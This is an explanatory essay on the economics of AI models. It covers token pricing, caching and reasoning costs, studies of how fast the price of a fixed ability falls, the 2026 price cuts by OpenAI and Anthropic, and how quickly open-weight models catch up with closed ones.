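# Does cheap competition from older AI models force labs to keep building stronger ones?

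## How AI models are sold, and the argument that labs must keep advancing

A large AI model is a computer program that writes text or code in reply to a request. The strongest ones now carry out long jobs, such as repairing software, with little supervision. The companies that build these programs are called labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among their Chinese rivals. When a lab releases a stronger model, cheaper models tend to match it some months later, and many people conclude that the lab has to keep building stronger ones or lose its income. Whether they are right depends partly on how labs make models and charge for them.

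### Who makes, hosts and resells models

To create a model, a lab runs vast amounts of text and practice problems through specialised chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's answers are good. When training ends, the weights are a file. Someone has to load it onto chips in a data centre and run the model whenever a customer sends a request.

A lab can sell access to its models directly or through a cloud company. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's Claude models on their own clouds and bill customers for them, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Amazon also sells and bills for OpenAI's models, sometimes at prices different from OpenAI's own. Resellers are a third option. One of them, OpenRouter, sells access to models from nearly every major developer through a single connection, and is the source of the largest public record of model use. Zhang,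 Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, explain that an OpenRouter customer can switch models by changing one string of text in a program, and pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee.

Cheap models threaten firms that depend on selling models, as the Chinese writer 心怡 (2026) points out in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*. But they help firms that sell computing, such as the chip maker Nvidia and the cloud provider Microsoft, because lower prices increase use.

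Some labs publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can then download such an open-weight model and run it, for themselves or for others for a fee, and the lab has no practical way to take the weights back. (Open-weight models need not be open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.) Even if the weights are free, whoever runs the model still pays for chips and electricity. In October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a paid model and three days later gave away the weights of another. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can set the price in a market without winning much of it. A buyer who could switch to a free model can bargain with the lab whose model it uses now.

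A frontier model is one of the few most capable models on sale at a given date. A trailing model is one whose abilities other models have matched or passed, whatever its age. Weights do not wear out, so a model from 2024 answers questions as well today as it did on release. It has become less competitive only because a better model, or an equally good and cheaper one, has come out. A small model can be a trailing model on the day it is released. Open-weight models are mostly trailing models, but one could also be a frontier model.

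### How sellers meter use

Software developers use a model through an API, which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. The seller measures each request in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and charges separately for several kinds of them. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including the question, the instructions and any attached documents. Output tokens are what the model produces. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, five times as much for every model on Anthropic's current price list.

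Many models now generate long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for these reasoning tokens but never see the raw text. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* includes a sample record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, so the customer would pay for all 1,186 but see only 162. IntuitionLabs (2026) compared the billing rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and found that all four charge for reasoning at the output rate.

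There is also a discount for repetition. A customer-service program might send the same manual along with every question, and the seller can store its processed form, or cache it, instead of working through it afresh each time. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most of its models, a tenth of the normal price to read it back. Each reading restarts the clock. Ten questions in quick succession would therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of sending the manual once, where a customer without the cache would pay ten times. On Anthropic's newest large models the discount for reading is deeper still. Leaving aside the charge for storing text, the bill for one request is:

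bill = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cache price) + ((visible answer + reasoning) × output price)

All this makes it hard to say which of two models is cheaper. Customers care about the cost of finishing a task, which the blogger thomaaaskirk, in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, describes as the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. A model at half the price per token costs more if it uses three times as many tokens. Anthropic's newer models also break the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than its older ones did, so a customer's bill can rise even when the list price stays the same.

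Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, describes three ways the company sells its models: pay-per-token API access, which brings in the most revenue and requires no minimum commitment; contracts in which a large customer reserves capacity at a fixed rate; and monthly subscriptions to the Claude app for individuals. Subscriptions put the risk of heavy use on the lab because the fee stays the same however much the subscriber uses the model. A light user is very profitable, but a heavy one can cost the lab more than they pay.

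### One large cost and many small ones

A lab pays once to create a model, before it has sold anything. Zhang and colleagues put a frontier training run alone at hundreds of millions of dollars, and failed experiments and researchers' salaries add to that. Each answer then costs only the computing needed to produce it, which is called the serving cost. This cost is small for one answer, but it never gets close to zero, unlike the cost of distributing another copy of an ordinary program, because every reply occupies a chip and uses power.

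Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting serving costs, but not research, staff or marketing. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that estimates of Anthropic's gross margin from its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, differ by about twenty percentage points. The estimates vary with whether they subtract the fees Anthropic pays to cloud partners and where they count the computing that free users consume.

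An invented example shows why margin matters. Suppose a lab spends $600 million creating a model. Customers pay $100 million a month for it, and serving them costs $40 million. The gross margin is 60%, which leaves $60 million a month to repay the lab's research spending, so it breaks even in ten months. After four months a cheaper rival matches the model, and the lab halves its price to keep its customers. Revenue falls to $50 million while serving costs stay at $40 million, so the money available to repay research falls by five sixths, to $10 million a month. The lab has recovered $240 million by then, and at the new rate it needs another three years to recover the rest.

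If the lab keeps its price and loses half its customers instead, revenue again falls to $50 million, but serving cost also falls, to $20 million, because there is less work to do. That leaves $30 million a month, a gross margin of 60% as before. A model can therefore keep a healthy gross margin while it is losing its customers. The cost of research has to be covered by the total of (price − serving cost) × tokens sold over the model's earning life, which is the period in which it brings in enough above its serving cost to help repay research. Growth in the number of tokens sold can make up for a falling price.

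### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument is short:

1. The price of any given ability falls fast.
2. Rivals match a new model within months, partly by copying it.
3. So the new model's margin shrinks before it has repaid the research behind it.
4. Customers pay a premium only for the best model.
5. So a lab that stops advancing cannot pay its way.

Thomaaaskirk argues that a lab that cannot be the cheapest must be the best, because customers can switch models by changing one setting and rivals can train cheaply on a leading model's answers. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from sales records, that a firm that stops improving its model loses value as fast as the frontier advances. However, their records come from OpenRouter, whose buyers can leave more easily than most. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, agrees that models have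 become commodities but thinks labs can also survive by reselling other companies' models and owning the software through which customers use them.

In his reply, Tunguz accepts most of the premises but rejects the conclusion. His key word is "commodity". A product becomes a commodity when buyers treat rival versions as interchangeable and choose on price, as they do with coal or paper. Textbook economics predicts that competition will then push the price down towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for a model is the serving cost, leaving no money for research. But the commodities are individual models, and a company can sell other things.

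The premises are separate claims about the world, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

A researcher can test the premise that the price of a given ability falls steeply by fixing a score on a standard test, finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and tracking the price. A steep fall across many tests, in the cost of finished tasks as well as tokens, would confirm the premise. The premise would fail if cheap models used so many more tokens that they offset their low prices, or if they matched the score but did badly at real work. It concerns a fixed ability, not the best one on sale. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up*, describes "model-year" pricing, in which older abilities get cheap while the newest stay expensive. Even a steep fall would not show much about profit by itself, because better chips and software could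 cut the cost of serving models just as fast, leaving the percentage margin unchanged.

Catch-up time is the number of months a cheaper model takes to match a frontier model on a stated measure, counted from the frontier model's release. Short catch-up times on many different measures would support the argument that labs must keep advancing, especially if the measures include tests the rival could not have seen in training. The argument would be undermined if catch-up times were long or growing, or if rivals caught up on published tests but stayed behind on long, messy jobs. Release dates can understate a lab's lead, because the lab may keep its strongest model for its own use.

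The claim about copying needs its own evidence. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires much of the other's ability, and it can cost a fraction of what the original did. If labs blocked distillation and rivals then fell further behind, copying would be an important part of how rivals keep up. If the gap did not widen, rivals would be catching up through their own research, and guarding outputs would not delay them much.

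Whether the margin shrinks too soon is the hardest of these to check from outside, because labs do not publish each model's monthly revenue, serving cost and creation cost. If those figures showed that most models were overtaken before they had repaid their cost, they would confirm the premise; if most models broke even first, the argument would fail at this step. Zhang and colleagues found that labs rarely change the posted price of a closed model already on sale, and that its run ends mainly because other firms release newer models. On that evidence, the second version of the invented example, with a steady price and departing customers, is nearer to the usual case than the price cut. Even full accounts could mislead, because much of what a lab learns in building one model goes into the next, so charging all the research to a single model makes its finances look worse than they are.

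The premise that customers pay extra only for the best model predicts that buyers will desert a model soon after a better one appears, and that a trailing model will earn little above its serving cost. Customers who stay with an overtaken model at a price well above that cost would count against the premise. The research firm PitchBook expects many such customers. Its *Anthropic* (2026) holds that leads on tests fade within a year or so but the cost of switching does not, because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool deep into their own systems. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (the letters stand for "state of the art") raises a different problem for the premise, finding that most tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the top rank. This could mean that most buyers don't need the best model, but an expensive model can have a small share of the tokens and a large share of the money.

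The argument concludes that a lab that stops advancing cannot pay its way. The best evidence would come from companies that did stop, or fell well behind, and from how the revenue they lost compared with what they saved. A lab that stops no longer has to pay for the next model, and the money it spent on the last one is already gone, so to stay in business it needs only to cover its serving cost, its remaining staff and its debts. It might manage that with a trailing model and loyal customers, or in the way Tunguz suggests. The conclusion would stand if firms in that position lost customers faster than they could cut costs. Statements from the labs themselves are weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research, but a company writes a prospectus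 to raise money for its plans and to protect itself if they fail. "Cannot pay its way" might also mean either bankruptcy or only a smaller company with disappointed shareholders, and proving the second would not prove the first.

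## How fast the price of a given ability falls

The first premise is about the price of a fixed level of ability. People often confuse that price with the list price of the newest model or the cost of finishing a task, but in 2026 the three moved in different directions.

### Fixed ability, newest model, finished task

The price of GPT-3's level of performance fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021. By late 2024, Watkins notes, a model that performed equally well cost six cents per million.

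The list price of the newest models shows no such trend. OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model launched at $60 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-3. The flagships that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

The cost of finishing a task can rise even while tokens get cheaper. Watkins imagines the price of a unit of AI work falling from $1 to 10 cents while the job grows from one unit to fifty, which raises the bill from $1 to $5. Agents, models that work through a job in many steps, cause much of this growth because they process everything they have read so far again at every step. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers started using a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

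A cheap model can also waste tokens. *OckBench* (2025), which tests how efficiently models reason, compares two models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The small one used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of the problems, while the large one used 26,200 and solved 67.5%. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens for each problem it solved, compared with 39,000 for the large one, so it saves money only if its tokens cost less than about a fourteenth as much.

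Sometimes the cheap model does cost far less. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that, at the list prices of October 6, 2026, a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese model. That 150-fold difference is in the cost per attempt, whether or not the answer was right. Part of the saving comes from doing less work. The models that the paper classes as thorough investigators averaged $1.97 per task, while those that answered prematurely or stopped early averaged 15 to 18 cents.

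How the cost of a run breaks down depends on the job. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which mostly used test questions with short answers, hidden reasoning made up a median 94.7% of the cost of runs that used it. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent did long coding jobs using Moonshot's model Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90% to 94% of its tokens but only 27% to 38% of the cost, while output made up about 3% of the tokens and half the cost or slightly more.

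### What the price studies measured

Some studies report the factor by which a price falls in a year, and others report its half-life, the time it takes to halve. A price with a half-life of h years falls by a factor of 2^(1/h) each year. A price that falls by a factor of f each year has a half-life of 12 × ln 2 / ln f months. For example, a price with a half-life of 1.10 years falls by a factor of 2^(1/1.10), or about 1.9, each year, and a price that falls tenfold each year has a half-life of 12 × 0.693 / 2.303, or about 3.6 months.

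The most quoted figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its researchers used six tests covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat. For each record score on a test, they found each later model that matched it at a new lowest price, then fitted an exponential trend to the prices. They averaged input and output prices in a ratio of three to one, and left out reasoning models because they use many more tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price of matching GPT-4 fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024, and the fitted trend falls 40-fold a year. Across all tests and record scores, the rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

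The top of that range is based on little data. The steepest trend line, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, uses four models over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens. The figure of 900-fold a year assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. At that pace, it would have fallen from 12 cents to about a hundredth of a cent in another year.

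Epoch's figures are prices per token, and later models use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model through a whole test, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them, and fitted this equation:

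log(cost of running the test) = a + b × (score, rescaled) + c × (time)

The coefficient c gives the yearly fall in cost for an unchanged score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mathematics test and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. The SWE-bench Verified estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its confidence interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. High scores got cheaper much faster than low ones, with the cost falling 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

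The same data also show the cost of the best available score rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen: if computing gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much. Epoch AI has argued that these high costs don't last, because the price of each new ability soon starts to fall.

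*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports much slower declines. Du collected 62 dated list prices from 2020 to 2026 and grouped the models by input price into economy (below $0.50 per million tokens), mid-tier ($0.50 to $5) and flagship (above $5). The price half-lives were 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 for mid-tier models and 3.59 for flagships. Time explains only 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and 3% in flagship prices, so flagship prices show practically no trend.

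But sorting models by price hides most of the fall in the price of a given ability. When a new economy model matches last year's flagship, the price of that ability drops tenfold or more, yet the average price in each tier may not change. Du's own headline comparison is between GPT-3 at $60 in June 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about 3.9-fold a year, twice the economy tier's rate. The tiers are better evidence that labs have kept charging flagship prices for their newest models.

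*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, not just its cheapest models, using 21,024 list prices and an ability score estimated for each model from public test results. It found that between January 2025 and July 2026 individual models' prices fell only 7% a year, while the price of a given ability fell about 40% a year. The whole difference came from new models that entered at about the price of the ones they surpassed. Half of the fall in the price of a given ability came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared in the data, and there was no fall from January to July 2026.

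The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an estimate close to Zhu's. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. The OECD also warns that agents may raise the effective cost of using AI even as token prices fall.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What it follows | Yearly fall | Half-life |
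|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model above a score, per token | 9 to 900-fold (median 50) | 3.8 months to 5 weeks (median 2.1 months) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score | 5 to 10-fold | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Du | List prices, economy tier | 1.9-fold | 1.10 years |
| Du | List prices, mid-tier | 1.6-fold | 1.55 years |
| OECD | Quality-adjusted index | 2-fold | about 1 year |
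| Zhu | All list prices, at equal ability | 1.7-fold | 1.4 years |
| Zhu | Each model's own list price | 1.07-fold | about 10 years |

The estimates differ mostly because the studies track different things. Epoch and Gundlach track the cheapest model that can do the job, which is what matters to a buyer willing to switch. Zhu and the OECD describe the whole market, where many models stay on sale at prices that no longer look attractive. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level, the price per token fell by 37% a year at the middle of the early-2025 ability range and by 57% at the top quarter. This is still far slower than Epoch's median, partly because the periods differ. Epoch's data end in February 2025, after small models had brought a burst of price cuts, and excluding data from before 2024 raised its median from 50-fold to 200-fold.

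The tests are another source of disagreement. If a model saw the questions during training, its score overstates its ability and makes that ability look cheaper than it is. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine tests that could be checked. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the estimate, the yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%.

The cost of a finished task matters most to customers, and the evidence on it is thinner. Zhu could not establish that this cost has fallen, but had only one set of token counts, from summer 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. A newer estimate from Epoch AI is that it falls 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, Epoch's researchers tracked the cheapest way to complete a task since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised its small model GPT-5.6 Luna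 as matching the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, roughly a 17-fold fall. OpenAI was promoting its own product, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

A reasonable estimate is that the price of a given ability, as measured by tests, falls 5 to 15-fold a year, so the premise of rapidly falling prices holds for buyers content with last year's ability. A lab's own prices don't necessarily fall that fast. By Zhu's measure, the price of a model already on sale hardly changed until the summer of 2026.

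### The price cuts of 2026

Flagship models got more expensive in the first half of the year. OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, then doubled both prices for its successor, GPT-5.5. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 at $10 and $50, twice the price of its Opus models. By contrast, DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 and $0.28.

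Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists what the two labs did next. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 (launch offer, permanent from August 10) | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 |
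| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 4 | 20 | 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1.00 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |

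OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, three weeks after launch, though such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It also cut the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the strongest of the family, unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that Luna at its highest reasoning setting had the same test score as March's GPT-5.4 and, after the cut, about a thirteenth of its price per token.

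Anthropic mostly responded with new models and cheaper cached input. It kept Fable 5.1 at its predecessor's prices of $10 and $50 but cut the cached price by 75%. Woolf estimates that this lowered the cost of using the model by 70% to 75%, reasoning that cached text makes up nearly all of a coding agent's bill. That looks too high for many users. With the mix of tokens that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* gives for its coding tasks, the saving would be between 20% and 28%, because output makes up so much of the cost. With the same mix, the cost falls about 70% from GPT-5.6 Sol in June to GPT-6.1 Sol in September, close to Woolf's 75%.

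Labs also undercut their own flagships. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier at two and a half times the input and output price. Woolf judged GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier and cost five times as much. In both cases the flagship's list price did not change, but the price of the same ability fell by more than half within a month.

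By October 6 the models compared in *Same Context, Different Agents* cost between 6 cents and $10 per million input tokens, and between 40 cents and $50 per million output tokens. Woolf's record, which runs to October 25, shows no further price cut by either lab, though DeepSeek had updated its cheap V4.1 Flash that month. By then the average price per token on Vercel, a service that passes customers' requests to many labs' models, had fallen to 43% of its April level, though total spending on the service had risen.

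### Cheaper serving or rivalry

A price cut makes it harder for a lab to recover its research spending only if it shrinks the lab's profit margin. The effect therefore depends on how much of the price drop came from lower serving costs and how much from competition.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate falling serving costs from shrinking margins. Competition among hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model near the cost of serving it, so the price should fall mainly because serving gets cheaper. In their data, the price of a given mathematics score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but 4.7-fold for open-weight ones, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for shrinking margins. On science questions the rates were 5.3 and 4.6, so shrinking margins explain very little. They divided the open-weight rate by the improvement in chips and got about 3-fold a year from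 better algorithms, the largest single cause. The confidence intervals are wide, and the data end before the price cuts of 2026. Epoch studied earlier prices and found no clear evidence either way on margins.

Du attributes nearly all of the fall to software and model design and none to hardware. But Du's method credits technology with any fall in price that hardware can't explain, which would include falls caused by lower profit margins. Du does think competition affected the price of reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek then offered R1 for 55 cents. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since no firm could sell reasoning that cheaply if it were inherently expensive. That conclusion is too strong, because R1 may have cost less to run than o1.

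OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the Luna price cut as savings passed on to customers and gives two figures that allow a rough check. OpenAI credits Sol's rewrite of the core code that runs GPT-5.6 on its chips, together with related engineering, with cutting serving costs by 20%. It also says Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

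If both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, its serving cost would have fallen to about 70% of what it was (0.80 / 1.15), while its price fell to 20%. The new price could cover the new cost only if serving cost had been at most 29% of the old price (0.20 / 0.70), which means a gross margin of at least 71% before the cut. A margin of 80% would have dropped to 30%. OpenAI may have made other savings on Luna that it did not quantify, but the published ones explain less than half of the price cut.

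The pattern of the cuts also suggests that competition drove them. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, where DeepSeek was strongest, by 80%. It cut the price of its middle model by 20% and left the price of its best model unchanged. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Competition had been increasing for weeks. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* counted new models from Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot within eight days of July, all at lower prices. SpaceX's cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

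Cheaper serving is a more plausible explanation for the price cut on Opus 5.5. Anthropic said that the model needs less computing than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this, and engineering improvements could account for cuts of 20% on input and output and 60% on cached text. Serving has also become cheaper across the industry. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much agent work. At that average pace, efficiency would cut the cost of a given piece of work by about 44% in a year. OpenAI cut Sol's prices faster than that, by 60% on input and 67% on output in three months.

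OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol within hours of Opus 5.5, and both labs said they were passing on savings. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, calling this a price war that was eating into the labs' ability to profit. Savings and competition can both explain the lower prices, because a lab without close rivals could keep the savings. On July 30 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had become 20% cheaper to serve, but it left Sol's price at $5 and $30. It first discounted Sol three weeks later, in a three-month offer.

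## How quickly rivals and open-weight models catch up

A lab comes under pressure to cut prices when its customers can get comparable work elsewhere. If rivals match a new model within months, the lab can charge a premium for it only until then. Catch-up time measures this period. The cheaper model that ends it can come from the same lab, as when Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the level of Fable 5.1 in three weeks, or from another closed lab, but most measurements concern open-weight models.

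### When the clock starts and stops

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days the major open-weight releases since May 2024 lagged behind closed models. The lag runs from the first day a publicly sold closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index in *AI Trends*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of all its tests into a single estimate of general ability. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

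Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on September 1. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, and no better open-weight model had come out. Fable 5.1's catch-up time is 64 days, the period in which no open-weight model could match it. The 93-day figure measures how long ago any model first reached the level of the best open-weight model. It grows daily and drops whenever a new open-weight leader appears. If a new leader came out every 60 days, always 60 days behind, this figure would range from 60 to 120 and average 90. Studies that average over every day therefore report longer lags than studies that look only at release days.

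The Next Web reported that Moonshot was already selling access to K3.1 Pro from October 23, so a paying customer could replace Fable 5.1 after 52 days. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but a lab earns nothing on a model it doesn't sell, so the public dates matter more here. On December 3, Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. The time open-weight models take to match Fable 5.2 will be unknown until one reaches 368.

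### One model, five different lags

Estimates of the lag depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of dates. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro, released in April 2026, level with American models about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis' older Intelligence Index, gives a similar figure. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and got eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports different lags for short and long hacking tasks.

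| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, a 32-step simulated attack | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

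CAISI scored models with a method used for school exams. A model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 tests. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to its tests before seeing the results. Each 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5, then the strongest, got 1,260.

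Most of V4 Pro's deficit came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 90% on the well-known science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 91% for Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% against 60% on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles. A developer can train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its ability. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimates may understate the gap.

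The measured gap also depends on task length. On UK AISI's 70 short tasks, which each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, matched closed models four months older. On the institute's simulated company network, where a full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

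A broader measure of long jobs gives a shorter lag. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, estimates the length of job, in hours of human work, that a model finishes half the time. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data and found open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of job that closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could manage jobs 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. Opus 4.6 managed about 12 hours, which implies about 7 for open-weight models released around the same time. By this estimate, a lab's advantage lies in jobs of roughly 7 to 12 hours, since both kinds of model can do shorter jobs and neither can be relied on for longer ones.

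Kimi K3 did best with human voters. It entered the Frontend Code Arena, where developers choose between websites built by two unnamed models, in first place, so it had no lag there. On a test of work in a computer terminal, it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional documents, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla, which collected these scores, notes that vendors ran most of the tests themselves.

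Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ranked K3 above Fable 5 on their own set of tests. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because they don't trust tests to stand in for real work.

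### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between closed and open-weight models is closing fast. They divide the history of language models into three eras. In each, a closed lab jumped ahead and others then worked out how. For each era, they ran the tests people cared about at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model. Open-weight models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, from its release in March 2023 to that of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. In the present era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

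Three eras are little evidence for such a trend. The latest figures are also 56% and 71% of the one before, so only the lower one is close to half. A similar extrapolation has already failed once. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through the lags on one Artificial Analysis score and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, though the company warned that a single benchmark was not the whole picture. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

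Epoch AI found that the lag between open-weight and closed models has widened slightly, averaging four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026, compared with three from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Its scores combine many tests and carry some error, so it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamples of the data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to actually be higher, the lag rose to six months.

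Epoch also measured the gap in points, and the result supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch estimates elsewhere that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. OpenAI needed more than eight months to cover roughly the same distance, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

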